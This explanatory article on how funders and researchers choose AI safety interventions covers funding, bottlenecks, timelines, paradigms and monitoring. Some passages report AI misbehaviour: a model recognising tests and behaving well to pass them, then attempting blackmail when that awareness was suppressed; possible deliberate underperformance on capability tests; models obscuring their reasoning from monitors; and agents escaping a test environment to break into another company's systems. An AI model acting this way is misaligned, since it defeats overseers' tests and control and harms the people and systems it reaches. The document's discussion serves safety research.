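# Choosing between AI safety interventions: bottlenecks, time horizons and dependence on current AI architectures

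## The choice and what determines it

AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because the systems pursue goals their makers never intended. The field has had little money for a task of that size. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a best guess of under $5 billion for all the philanthropic funding that AI safety had received by mid-2026. Anyone who works in the field or funds it therefore has to choose among *safety interventions*, which are projects, grants or policies meant to lower the chance of such a catastrophe.

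Much of the disagreement about that choice concerns time. The science of AI safety is immature, and *field-advancing work* tries to develop it, mainly by producing concepts, methods or trained people that later safety research will need. A *near-term tool* is a technique or test that reduces risk from AI systems in use now or due within about two years. Some people also favour a *capability intervention*, which makes AI systems more able, because they expect the added ability to help safety. For example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. One proposed research question is whether extra training can make a model better at defending computer systems while barely improving its skill at attacking them.

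### Who chooses

Researchers choose between interventions when they decide what to spend their working years on. The consultancy Arb Research publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, partly to show newcomers their options, and the third edition contains around 800 links. The agendas it covers range from deleting dangerous knowledge from a trained model to reverse-engineering the computations inside one. Researchers cannot easily switch agendas, since someone who has spent years on learning theory would need time to become skilled at building monitors.

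Philanthropic funders choose on a larger scale. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the next largest funder, the OpenAI Foundation, at about $250 million for the year. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking. Hazell also describes grantmakers who recruit founders for organisations that do not yet exist, so funders partly determine which projects they can choose from.

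The laboratories that build AI run their own safety teams and also pool money for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, administers a joint AI Safety Fund, and the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients who share more than $5 million. One of them, Apollo Research, is building monitors to detect scheming by AI agents, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended goals. Laboratories also have influence beyond their grants, because they decide how to train the models that everyone else's tools have to work on.

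Governments influence the choice by funding work and setting priorities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and advises on how to build them safely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) lists the near-term technical practices that AISI considers most urgent, on the grounds that AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk and that risks now appear during development itself. But AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a pooled research fund that Manifund puts at over £27 million, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers, and some of AISI's own alignment researchers have left to work on theory.

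### A theory programme and a monitor

Those researchers founded Resolution with Timaeus, a group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. The nonprofit launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent and wants 40 to 80 staff within two years. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (Irving et al., 2026) calls most of the laboratories' approaches to alignment "reactive", meaning that the methods work but nobody can say in a principled way when they will fail. Resolution is looking for reasons to expect that a model's good behaviour in training and tests will carry over to long, large-scale tasks in the world, where a laboratory cannot easily observe it.

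A better scientific theory of deep learning might supply such reasons, for instance by ruling out certain outcomes from what is known about the training data and the optimisation process. An *asymptotic guarantee* would be more exact. It is a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and the amount of data are large enough. Theorists have such guarantees for some reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards, but not for neural networks. Resolution plans to prove them under simplifying assumptions about training, rather than for neural networks themselves, and then to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can.

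Irving and colleagues write that all of their bets could fail and that they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed. Coefficient Giving nonetheless gave Resolution $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum and $52 million depends on hiring and on the need for computing power. A second theory-led institute, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), appeared in August 2026. It takes cryptography as its model, so researchers define a safety property exactly and then design mechanisms whose guarantees they can analyse before deployment. Its founders accept that testing finds failures, but point out that it cannot show that a whole class of failures is absent.

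The boundary with near-term work is blurred. Irving and colleagues hope that a long-term programme to better understand learning will soon change how laboratories train their models. Resolution still counts as field-advancing because of its main product.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning is a much clearer example of a near-term tool. Current reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or another AI system checks those steps for signs of trouble, such as a plan to get around an instruction. If the check finds any, an automatic safeguard can stop the model or a human can review the case. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. It also requires no general theory of how neural networks learn.

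Monitoring a model's written reasoning requires that the written steps reflect the reasoning that actually produces the answer, and that training has not taught the model to obscure them, as Arb Research notes. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere worry that changing the training procedure or data, or simply scaling up the present algorithms, could remove these conditions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from 2 December, also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops. So a monitor that is ready next year can be useless ten years later. Resolution's theory could hold for decades, but it could also arrive too late.

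### Paradigms, timelines and the next dollar

*Paradigm* has two meanings in these arguments, and writers switch between them. In AI, it means the dominant way of building systems, which is currently to pretrain large neural networks on text and other data and then train them further. In a science, it means the shared problems, methods and standards that Thomas Kuhn described in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. On most accounts, AI safety lacks a paradigm in Kuhn's sense and is therefore a *pre-paradigmatic field*, one whose members do not yet agree on its central problems or on what counts as good work.

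Sources differ on how deep the disagreement goes. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* uses a dictionary definition of a pre-paradigmatic science as one with no consensus about "the true nature of the subject matter and how to approach it". *Pre-paradigmatic*, by Dovetail, a group that works on the mathematics of goal-directed systems, makes the milder claim that there is rough agreement on which phenomena and problems need a paradigm, but none on the concepts and methods for tackling them. Kuhn's scheme may not fit AI safety very well, because he argued from historical case studies of sciences that sought to explain something, whereas AI safety also has to build something that works.

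The engineering sense of "paradigm" matters for a different reason, which is that a paradigm can end. *Conceptual issues in AI safety*, a 2018 essay, questions the assumption that solutions to the safety problems of present systems will still be relevant when the long-run problems become pressing, because the technology may have changed by then. It concludes that a bet on present-day safety work should reflect how long the bettor expects the current paradigm to last. A method's *transfer* is the extent to which it still works on AI systems built differently from those it was developed on.

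How long a safety method has to last depends on when *transformative AI* arrives. This is AI that could change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of scientific progress or by taking over if it is misaligned (if its goals differ from the intended ones). A person's *timelines* are a probability distribution over its arrival date. "Around 2030" doesn't specify a distribution, since two people can both say it and disagree entirely about the chance that it arrives in 2045.

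Timelines alone do not determine what to work on. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, told Reed in an interview that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, yet he still backs theory. The choice also depends on *leverage*, the expected impact of a given effort if AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive late can still prepare for an early arrival if their effort would have more impact in that case, and someone who expects an early arrival can prepare for a late one for the same reason.

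A chooser also needs the *marginal value* of a project: the extra good that one more dollar or one more year of labour does, given everything that other people are already doing. Marginal value can be low in an area of enormous importance. This happens when the area has a *bottleneck*, an input or unsolved problem that limits overall progress, so that more of anything else adds little. (People in AI safety dispute what their bottleneck is.)

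Many funders estimate marginal value with a framework of *importance, tractability and neglectedness*. According to the EA Forum, Holden Karnofsky first developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Coefficient Giving, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours presented. Importance is the good done for each per cent of a problem solved. Tractability is the per cent of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources, and neglectedness is the per cent increase in resources that an extra dollar buys. When the three are multiplied, the percentages cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase for a field that spends $100 million a year, but only 0.1% for one that spends $1 billion. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours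 gives neglectedness too much weight. The objection has some merit, since a field may be small because nobody yet knows how to use more money in it. The framework also treats units of resources as largely interchangeable, which suits grants better than careers, where it often matters more whether a particular person fills a particular gap.

### An accounting with dates in it

Importance, tractability and neglectedness compare whole problems at a single moment. They leave no explicit place for a deadline, and the deadline is most of what separates a monitor from a theory programme. The accounting used from here on puts it in. It is this reference's own device and not a formula from the literature:

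**Value of a project = the sum, over possible arrival dates of transformative AI, of: chance of that date × chance the work is ready by then × share of it that still applies × gain if it is ready and applies**

In symbols, V = Σ p(t) × f(t) × s(t) × g, summed over arrival dates *t*. The probabilities *p(t)* are a person's timelines and are the same for every project they consider. The chance of being ready, *f(t)*, depends on the project and can only rise as the date moves later. The applicable share, *s(t)*, measures transfer and tends to fall with later dates for a tool tied to present models. The gain, *g*, is how much the completed work reduces risk where it applies in full. The project's leverage at a given date is f(t) × s(t) × g.

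Because the factors multiply, a project contributes nothing at a given date if it is not ready by then or no longer applies. Funders differ in which factor they focus on. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* favours technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superhuman systems, which in effect requires a high *s(t)* at the risk of a low *f(t)*. Coefficient Giving addresses *p(t)* by having one team plan for transformative AI within the next few years while the others, organised by theme, hedge across dates.

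The formula's simplifications favour some projects over others. It assigns no value to unfinished work, so it undervalues theory, where a partial result can still be useful. It counts only protection in place when transformative AI arrives, so it undervalues monitors, even though one that catches a dangerous agent in 2028 has done some good whatever happens later. It values each project separately, whereas Irving and colleagues expect partial success in one area to fill gaps left by partial success in another, and give this as a core reason for housing several lines of research together. It also omits any increase in AI ability that safety research causes as a side effect.

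### Projects A and B

The running example compares two imaginary projects that cost the same, and all its numbers are invented. In the example, transformative AI arrives in 2029, 2035 or 2045. A person with the *broad view* gives these dates probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%, while a person with the *short view* gives them 70%, 20% and 10%.

Project A is a monitor for the written reasoning of current models. Its builders finish it in 2027, before any of the three dates, and it reduces risk by 1 unit (the size of the unit is arbitrary). Project B is a theory programme that reduces risk by 3 units if it succeeds in time, but its researchers may well not finish.

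| Transformative AI arrives in | Chance, broad view | Chance, short view | A ready by then | Share of A that applies | B ready by then | Share of B that applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 30% | 70% | 100% | 0.9 | 5% | 0.8 |
| 2035 | 40% | 20% | 100% | 0.4 | 50% | 0.8 |
| 2045 | 30% | 10% | 100% | 0.1 | 80% | 0.8 |

The falling share for Project A reflects the worry, at OpenAI and AISI, that written reasoning will become less informative as developers change how they train models. Project B has a 5% chance of being ready by 2029 because it would need luck to be ready that soon. Its constant share of 0.8 is the most generous entry in the table, since it assumes that theory about one kind of AI applies well to another, and much of what Resolution studies is the behaviour of neural networks specifically.

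## Finding what limits progress

How much an extra dollar or researcher achieves depends on how the inputs to research combine. The simplest rule is that the scarcest input determines output. Under this rule, a field with 1 unit of ideas, 4 units of researchers and 4 units of computing produces 1 unit of output. Doubling its researchers adds nothing, while doubling its ideas doubles output. Ideas remain the bottleneck until there are 4 units of them.

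If the inputs instead multiply with equal weight, output is the cube root of 1 × 4 × 4, or about 2.52. Doubling any one input multiplies output by the cube root of 2, a rise of 26%. Scarcity still matters because doubling the ideas takes 1 more unit, while doubling the researchers takes 4. If the inputs add, output is 9 and every unit adds the same amount, so it is best to buy the cheapest.

| Rule | Output now | Double the ideas | Double the researchers | Add 1 unit of researchers |
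|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcest input sets output | 1 | +100% | 0% | 0% |
| Inputs multiply | 2.52 | +26% | +26% | +8% |
| Inputs add | 9 | +11% | +44% | +11% |

Economists use the *elasticity of substitution* to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is zero when the scarcest input sets output, one when inputs multiply and infinite when they add. Many arguments about bottlenecks in AI safety are about this number, although few people describe them that way.

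The rule affects what a grant is worth even when everyone agrees on the value of the project. Take a grant that would double the staff of Project B, the imaginary theory programme. If the new staff raise its chance of being ready by 2035 from 50% to 60% and change nothing else, a person with the broad view should value the grant at 40% × 10% × 0.8 × 3, or about 0.1 units of risk reduction. If the programme is waiting for an idea that more staff would not produce, the grant is worth nothing, even though Project B is worth exactly what it was before. (Extra staff also help little where research steps have to follow one another.)

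Rory Fenton's work at a nonprofit in Tanzania illustrates the scarcest-input rule. The nonprofit had 25 full-time data collectors surveying farmers, but Fenton could analyse the results only three-eighths as fast as they came in. Fenton let the collectors sit idle for months at a time and hired a second analyst for 5% of the department's budget, and the number of reports produced rose by about half. But bottlenecks are easy to misidentify. In another job, Fenton calculated that buying 500 bottles to use 5 would save a vaccine project two valuable weeks, and later realised that the project was waiting for regulatory approval anyway.

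### Side problems and the main route

In February 2025 the alignment researcher John Wentworth used a story about route planning to argue that most work outside the bottleneck is wasted. Seven friends in San Francisco have to plan a drive to a hotel in Los Angeles without online maps. Alice works on the central problem, which is choosing the main highway. While she does, the others try to make small contributions. One plans the stretch from Monterey to San Luis Obispo, near the coast, and another finds a petrol station in Paso Robles. Two more plan outwards from the starting point and from the hotel. Alice then chooses Interstate 5, which runs inland, and the work of all four is wasted.

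The remaining two do better. One buys snacks, which will be useful whichever route they take. The other notices that the mountains north of Los Angeles have only a couple of easy passes, one on Interstate 5 and one near the coast, and works out how to reach the hotel from both.

Wentworth argues that a bottleneck is the part of a problem that is hardest or takes the most resources, so people will accept extra trouble elsewhere to solve it. If its solution clashes with the solution to a side problem, they will discard the side solution and find another. Anyone working on a side problem therefore has to produce something that fits the bottleneck's eventual solution, usually without knowing what that will be. Work that does not generalise this widely is most likely worth nothing. In the accounting used here, the applicable share *s(t)* of most side projects drops to zero once someone solves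 the central problem.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, replied that many fields have no such central problem. His examples included medicine, mechanical engineering, computer chess and AI development. People in these fields mostly improve small components that work together without much adjustment, and the improvements roughly multiply. He accepted that each of these fields had been through a paradigm shift, and that such a shift can make earlier work useless. But he did not think it obvious that AI safety would go through one while humans still do the research.

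Wentworth answered that such fields look this way because somebody has already solved their central problems, leaving only small improvements. He thought it extremely obvious that safety research will go through a paradigm shift before superintelligence. The two also disagreed about whether people could safely pass the research to AI systems first. By the end, Greenblatt agreed that the most extreme superintelligences, such as computers the size of a planet, would probably not run on machine learning. But he thought developers might first reach wildly superhuman AI by scaling up present methods, and could stay with those methods so that present safety tools still apply. Wentworth granted that someone could try this but thought it very unlikely to happen.

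A mechanical engineer in the discussion described robotics in a way that fits both positions. Over decades, the field has advanced through many small improvements, but in any given five years one or two large problems hold it back. These were once gearboxes, then perhaps motor power or processing speed, and are now mainly machine vision and batteries. A funder making a grant this year needs to know the current obstacle, so Wentworth's question is the right one even if Greenblatt is right about the long run.

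Wentworth's conclusion is still too strong for much safety work. It applies best when nobody can guess which highway Alice will choose. Someone who gives Interstate 5 a 65% chance can sensibly plan for it and accept a 35% chance of wasted effort. Another commenter suggested that a friend could also buy time with measures that would hold off disaster until Alice has finished, even though they would not solve the hardest version of the problem. Project A, the monitor, buys time in this way, so it has to work on the systems of its day but need not fit the eventual theory.

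### Easy problems and visible results

Wentworth also believes that most researchers avoid the central problem. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he attributes this mainly to selection. One newcomer studies how to make a model reveal what it knows about things its overseers cannot check. After a few months she understands why this is hard, sees that she has made no headway and moves to governance work. Another newcomer studies debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he keeps going and funders keep funding him. Anyone can see that he has results, even though nobody can easily measure how much either newcomer has contributed to humanity's survival.

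Wentworth argues that laboratories select among theories in a similar way. A chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI and also needs a safety strategy will adopt the ideas of whichever respected thinker is easiest to reconcile with racing. Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation: people reflexively turn away from a problem when they don't see where to start. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, because in his experience they more often see where to start.

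The essay annoyed many readers. One reviewer objected that much of what Wentworth criticises is researchers correctly prioritising tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical background of the field's recruits. Wentworth had already conceded that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on. His selection argument shows only that the field would fill up with tractable problems whether or not they mattered, so a research topic's popularity is not evidence for or against its value. Under the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness, an easy problem is worth nothing if solving it does no good. Someone who defends an easy project therefore has to explain how its result would reduce risk.

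The history of AI capabilities is somewhat reassuring, because important work succeeded even when it was unfashionable. The researcher Leo Gao pointed out to Wentworth that many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and that almost nobody noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale. Both turned out to be very important.

### Which input is scarce

Work piles up at a bottleneck, as unanalysed surveys did in Tanzania, and output rises when the bottleneck is relieved. AI safety has no agreed measure of output, so the evidence for its bottlenecks is mainly queues, vacancies and the judgement of people in the field. This evidence points most consistently to a shortage of experienced people. Some kinds of work have a different bottleneck, though, and each possible bottleneck would produce different signs.

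| Candidate | Observation that would show it binds |
|---|---|
| Ideas | Programmes with enough staff, money and computing stall at the same unsolved problem |
| Senior researchers and mentors | Capable juniors wait for supervision, and adding a mentor soon yields more independent researchers |
| Computing | Researchers postpone or shrink experiments that they have already designed, and extra computing changes which ones they run |
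| Model access | A team gets better answers inside a laboratory than outside with the same data and computing |
| Money | Funders reject proposals that they have assessed and would support with a larger budget |
| Grant assessment | Good proposals wait unread while money sits idle, and more assessors raise giving without lowering its quality |
| Adoption by laboratories | Methods that work in trials remain absent from the laboratories' own systems |

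Money does not currently seem to limit Coefficient Giving, the largest funder. When it invited proposals for technical safety research in 2025, it expected to spend about $40 million and had substantially more available if enough good applications arrived. It closed its request for proposals on AI governance in January 2026 because it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling gaps themselves.

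In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director there, concludes that the constraint is assessing grants. He estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million to grants in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that grantmaker, the money would usually sit unspent for another year.

The blogger Scott Alexander found this hard to reconcile with the fact that some organisations could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes assessed grants, hires people temporarily and moves millions of dollars within a month or two. He asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do the same, if that approach works. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other sources, some have further plans that don't meet Coefficient Giving's standard for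 returns, and some are waiting for staff to look at them. He added that the new staff would spend much of their time working out what is missing and recruiting founders, which takes far longer than judging applications.

Only the organisations that are waiting for staff clearly support his thesis. Funders require a minimum return because their money has other uses, now or later, so projects that fall below it are short of money in the ordinary sense. Another commenter estimated that AI safety has about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, which is only about three organisations of average size. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 is probably too low and that the relevant number is how many people *could* work in the field if funded. That is a reasonable measure, but nobody knows how many people it would include.

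Events after Muehlhauser's appeal in May are a better test. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, about as much as in all of 2025. It had shortened its investigations and simplified approval, so that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from just one person besides its main investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Assessment had apparently limited grantmaking, but partly because of the funder's own procedures. A commenter who suggested less rigour instead of more staff had suspected this. Larger grants also move more money per hour of assessment. It is too early to know whether quality held up, and Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main limit on its growth.

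These claims come from few independent sources. Muehlhauser was recruiting when he made his claim, and 80,000 Hours, which has heard the same from other major funders, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Even so, the constraint could tighten. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

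Smaller funds, by contrast, may be short of money. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. AISI made the first cut on criteria such as feasibility and the team's ability, so the roughly 700 early rejections are weak evidence of a shortage of money. The 41 shortlisted proposals that received nothing are stronger evidence, because a larger budget might have covered some of them. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. However, AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed and says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely.

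In 23 interviews in late 2025, hiring managers, research leads and funders described a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations hire people who need little supervision, preferably those a trusted colleague has worked with. Meanwhile, training fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and some leave places empty.

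This looks like a bottleneck in mentoring, though there is another explanation. Some rejected applicants believe that organisations turn away qualified people for vague reasons of "fit" and then complain of a talent shortage. Interviews with the people who rejected them cannot settle whether they are right. There would be stronger evidence of a bottleneck if a team hired another mentor and soon had more people working independently. Grantmaking provides some indirect evidence. Muehlhauser reports that recent graduates have done well as grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, but that it can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. The shortage of grant assessors therefore seems to be partly a shortage of senior people.

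AI tools have not relieved it so far. The interviewees found that senior engineers get much more out of AI coding agents than junior engineers, who often accept badly designed code and leave others to rewrite it.

**Model access and computing.** Most outside researchers cannot study how a leading model is trained by repeating the training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies also have internal models more capable than any they release. Even for released models, outside researchers depend on the developer for access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that many independent organisations work through public interfaces or get brief access before launch, rarely more than a few weeks ahead.

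In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how far other resources can make up for missing access, which is a question about elasticity. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three kinds of audit. They varied how much of the audited model's internal computation a probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large the probe was.

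In one audit, the probe had to detect whether a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however much data or computing they had. This fits the scarcest-input rule almost exactly, because neither data nor computing could make up for the lack of access. When the task was to detect lies by language models, more data could partly make up for it. On average, probes with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the internal layers scored 0.90, while probes with 100 transcripts and one layer scored 0.92. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and one layer scored 0.98. Computing helped little, and a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035. When the task was to measure how differently a classifier treats two groups, the outputs already contained the necessary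 information, so access mattered less than data and probe size.

So access can be decisive for one audit and nearly irrelevant to another. But the probes were tiny, so the results are poor evidence about whether large training experiments are short of computing power. Coefficient Giving evidently thinks some of its grantees need more, since it encourages them to ask for bigger computing budgets.

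A recent investigation shows how restricted access can be. OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers conducted the only outside inquiry, over six days in OpenAI's offices. The researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. More money or staff would not have lifted these restrictions.

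Ideas for projects are plentiful. Muehlhauser mentions dozens of organisations that Coefficient Giving would like somebody to start, including one to develop and promote better monitoring of models' written reasoning. The ideas Wentworth has in mind are conceptual advances, which could be scarce even though project ideas are plentiful.

The lie-detection experiment may offer a small example of such a shortage. With full access and the most data, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds, and extra data often made them worse on the new kinds. Perhaps the probes need examples of many more kinds of lie. Or researchers may not yet know what lies have in common, in which case more of the same resources would not help.

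Resolution's large grant will allow a much bigger test. If it fills its planned posts and still cannot bring its simplifying assumptions closer to how laboratories train models, a shortage of money or researchers will no longer be a convincing explanation. The bottleneck may be shifting to ideas anyway. In the 2025 interviews, most technical organisations wanted people who could quickly run experiments within an existing agenda. They expected that within two years people who create new agendas would become more valuable, because AI would do more of the routine work.

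Adoption by laboratories is the possible bottleneck with the least evidence. Engineers who add a safety method to a commercial model have to reduce harmful outputs without making the model less accurate or worse at coding, and laboratories fill these jobs mostly from their existing staff. An outside researcher can therefore develop a technique that works in a paper's experiments but have little influence on whether anyone uses it.

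Many of the field's leaders seem to think that institutions need more attention than techniques. In February 2026, 58 of them each chose up to three areas that most deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and efforts to influence companies were among the most popular choices, while only 15% chose technical safety research. Critics objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and the low vote may mean that technical research already has a large share of the money. But if adoption limits progress most, a second monitor adds little until some laboratory agrees to run the first, and a rule requiring laboratories to use the monitors they already have could help more than a better monitor.

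## Building the field or securing present systems

Field-advancing work and near-term tools differ in what they need, what they produce and how to tell whether they have worked. Agent foundations is the most theoretical kind of field-advancing work. Its researchers try to define mathematically what it means for a system to have goals, and to prove how such a system would behave. Basic interpretability is more experimental. Its researchers look inside trained neural networks and try to explain how the parts produce the network's behaviour.

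Dangerous-capability evaluations and misuse safeguards are near-term tools. To evaluate a dangerous capability, testers give a model tasks that would matter in a serious attack, such as breaking into a computer network, and measure how many it completes. The developer uses the result to decide whether to release the model and how strong its misuse safeguards should be. These safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests and running a second system that blocks dangerous answers.

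| Work | Main inputs | Output | How people check it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Mathematicians and years of their time | Definitions and theorems | They verify the proofs, then judge whether the definitions fit real systems | The theorem is correct but describes nothing that anyone builds |
| Basic interpretability | Researchers, trained models, computing | Explanations of a network's internal workings | They alter the parts that the explanation names and see if behaviour changes as predicted | The explanation omits something important or holds only for small models |
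| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Experts in the hazard, early access to models | A measured level of ability | They repeat the test with better prompts and equipment | Testers miss an ability, or the model recognises the test |
| Misuse safeguards | Engineers, examples of attacks, access to the product | Refused or blocked requests | Testers attack the system and count harmless requests that it blocks | A new attack gets through, or users lose too many legitimate answers |

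A tester can discover in an afternoon that a safeguard doesn't work. A mathematician can verify a proof fairly quickly, but it may take decades to learn whether its definitions describe the AI that people eventually build. Flaws in tests can also take a long time to notice, because a test can keep producing numbers after it has stopped measuring what its designers care about.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour and measured a rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wanted to know what it would do if it believed it was in real use. They took the difference in the internal activity produced by two contrasting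 prompts and used it as a *steering vector*, a direction along which researchers can push a model's internal state. When they subtracted this vector during the tests, which partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time.

The 8% figure is uncertain because the vector may have carried some concepts related to misalignment and so caused part of the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but considers it important to check. The result also depends on the choice of vector, since several others stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it attempt blackmail. Still, 0% was clearly the wrong number to rely on. These were alignment tests, but people testing for dangerous capabilities face a similar risk, since a model that recognises their test could deliberately do badly.

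Basic interpretability produced a very different result that year, which Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, summarises in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In 2022 researchers had traced how a language model picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Their *circuit*, the set of components that produces the behaviour, contained more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so this one simple behaviour involved over 1,500 channels, and the circuit did not cover the layers that process each word separately.

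Gao and colleagues trained small models from scratch, forcing most connections between components to be zero. They could then explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with that activity's average over all the pretraining text, and the behaviour survived. The 2022 researchers had averaged only over examples of the task, which is an easier test because those averages still contain whatever information the examples share.

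Gao acknowledges several limits. The team built new models that are easier to explain instead of explaining an existing one, though Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models. Neurons picked at random from the new models are much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. Every existing interpretability technique also scores zero on the strictest tests that researchers have devised.

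The audit taught a company something new about a product it was about to release, but explained little about how the model represents being tested. The circuit result explains a few small behaviours almost completely, but no developer can yet use it to make a decision. Its value depends mostly on whether later researchers build on it.

### How a field acquires a paradigm

Researchers build on each other's results more easily when they agree about what needs explaining. Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes the lack of such agreement in the early eighteenth century, when there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group thought that attraction and the generation of charge by friction were fundamental, and attributed repulsion to some kind of mechanical rebound. Another thought attraction and repulsion were equally fundamental.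 A third treated electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors. Each group had trouble explaining the effects that another group explained best.

Without a shared view of which facts matter, people collect whichever facts are easiest to find. Early accounts of electricity almost never mention that chaff is attracted to a rubbed glass rod and then bounces off. The bounce looked mechanical, so it seemed irrelevant. Kuhn adds that crafts such as medicine and metallurgy supplied many facts that casual observation would have missed, and that technology has therefore often helped new sciences emerge.

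Investigators who believed in an electrical fluid tried to bottle it, and in the mid-1740s at least two of them independently developed the Leyden jar, which stores charge. Benjamin Franklin then explained how the jar worked, which Kuhn considers the most effective argument for Franklin's theory. The theory won over the field even though it could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Electricians stopped arguing about foundations, built specialised equipment and studied selected effects in far more detail.

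A paradigm in this narrow sense is a specific achievement that others take as a model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that such an achievement suggests new puzzles and ways of approaching them, and provides the standard for judging proposed solutions. Money and institutions cannot replace that achievement. Kuhn observes that specialised journals and societies have usually come with a science's first paradigm, except in fields such as medicine and technology, which exist to meet an outside need. AI safety also exists to meet such a need, so its new institutes and training fellowships are weak evidence that it has a paradigm.

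Researchers disagree about how AI safety could get a paradigm. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, John Wentworth argues that people lack even the right *frames*, or ways of thinking about the problem. He therefore expects researchers to spend a lot of effort explaining their frames and tools to one another, as a necessary step towards a paradigm. His *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination* gives the example of Claude Shannon's information theory, developed at Bell Labs. The theory was useful straight away because it let engineers think about the content of a message separately from how they transmitted it, although practical compression methods for fitting more calls onto a telephone wire came later.

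Another alignment researcher objected that this misreads Kuhn. In this researcher's view, a paradigm emerges when somebody uses their own frame to solve a problem that people with other frames already consider important, not when people explain their frames to each other until they settle on a weighted average. Researchers should therefore, on this view, find out which problems the rival camps care about and spend less time trying to convert them.

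The history of electricity supports the objection, because one school won and the others gradually disappeared. But Kuhn also thinks that someone exploring at random might never have discovered the Leyden jar. The fluid school found it because of a frame that most electricians did not share. The objector accepts that researchers need to develop a frame before they can solve anything with it, so the remaining dispute is over how much time they should spend explaining an unproven frame to people who do not share it. If electricity is a good guide, they should spend little, though Shannon's case shows that a frame can be useful before it has produced a practical method.

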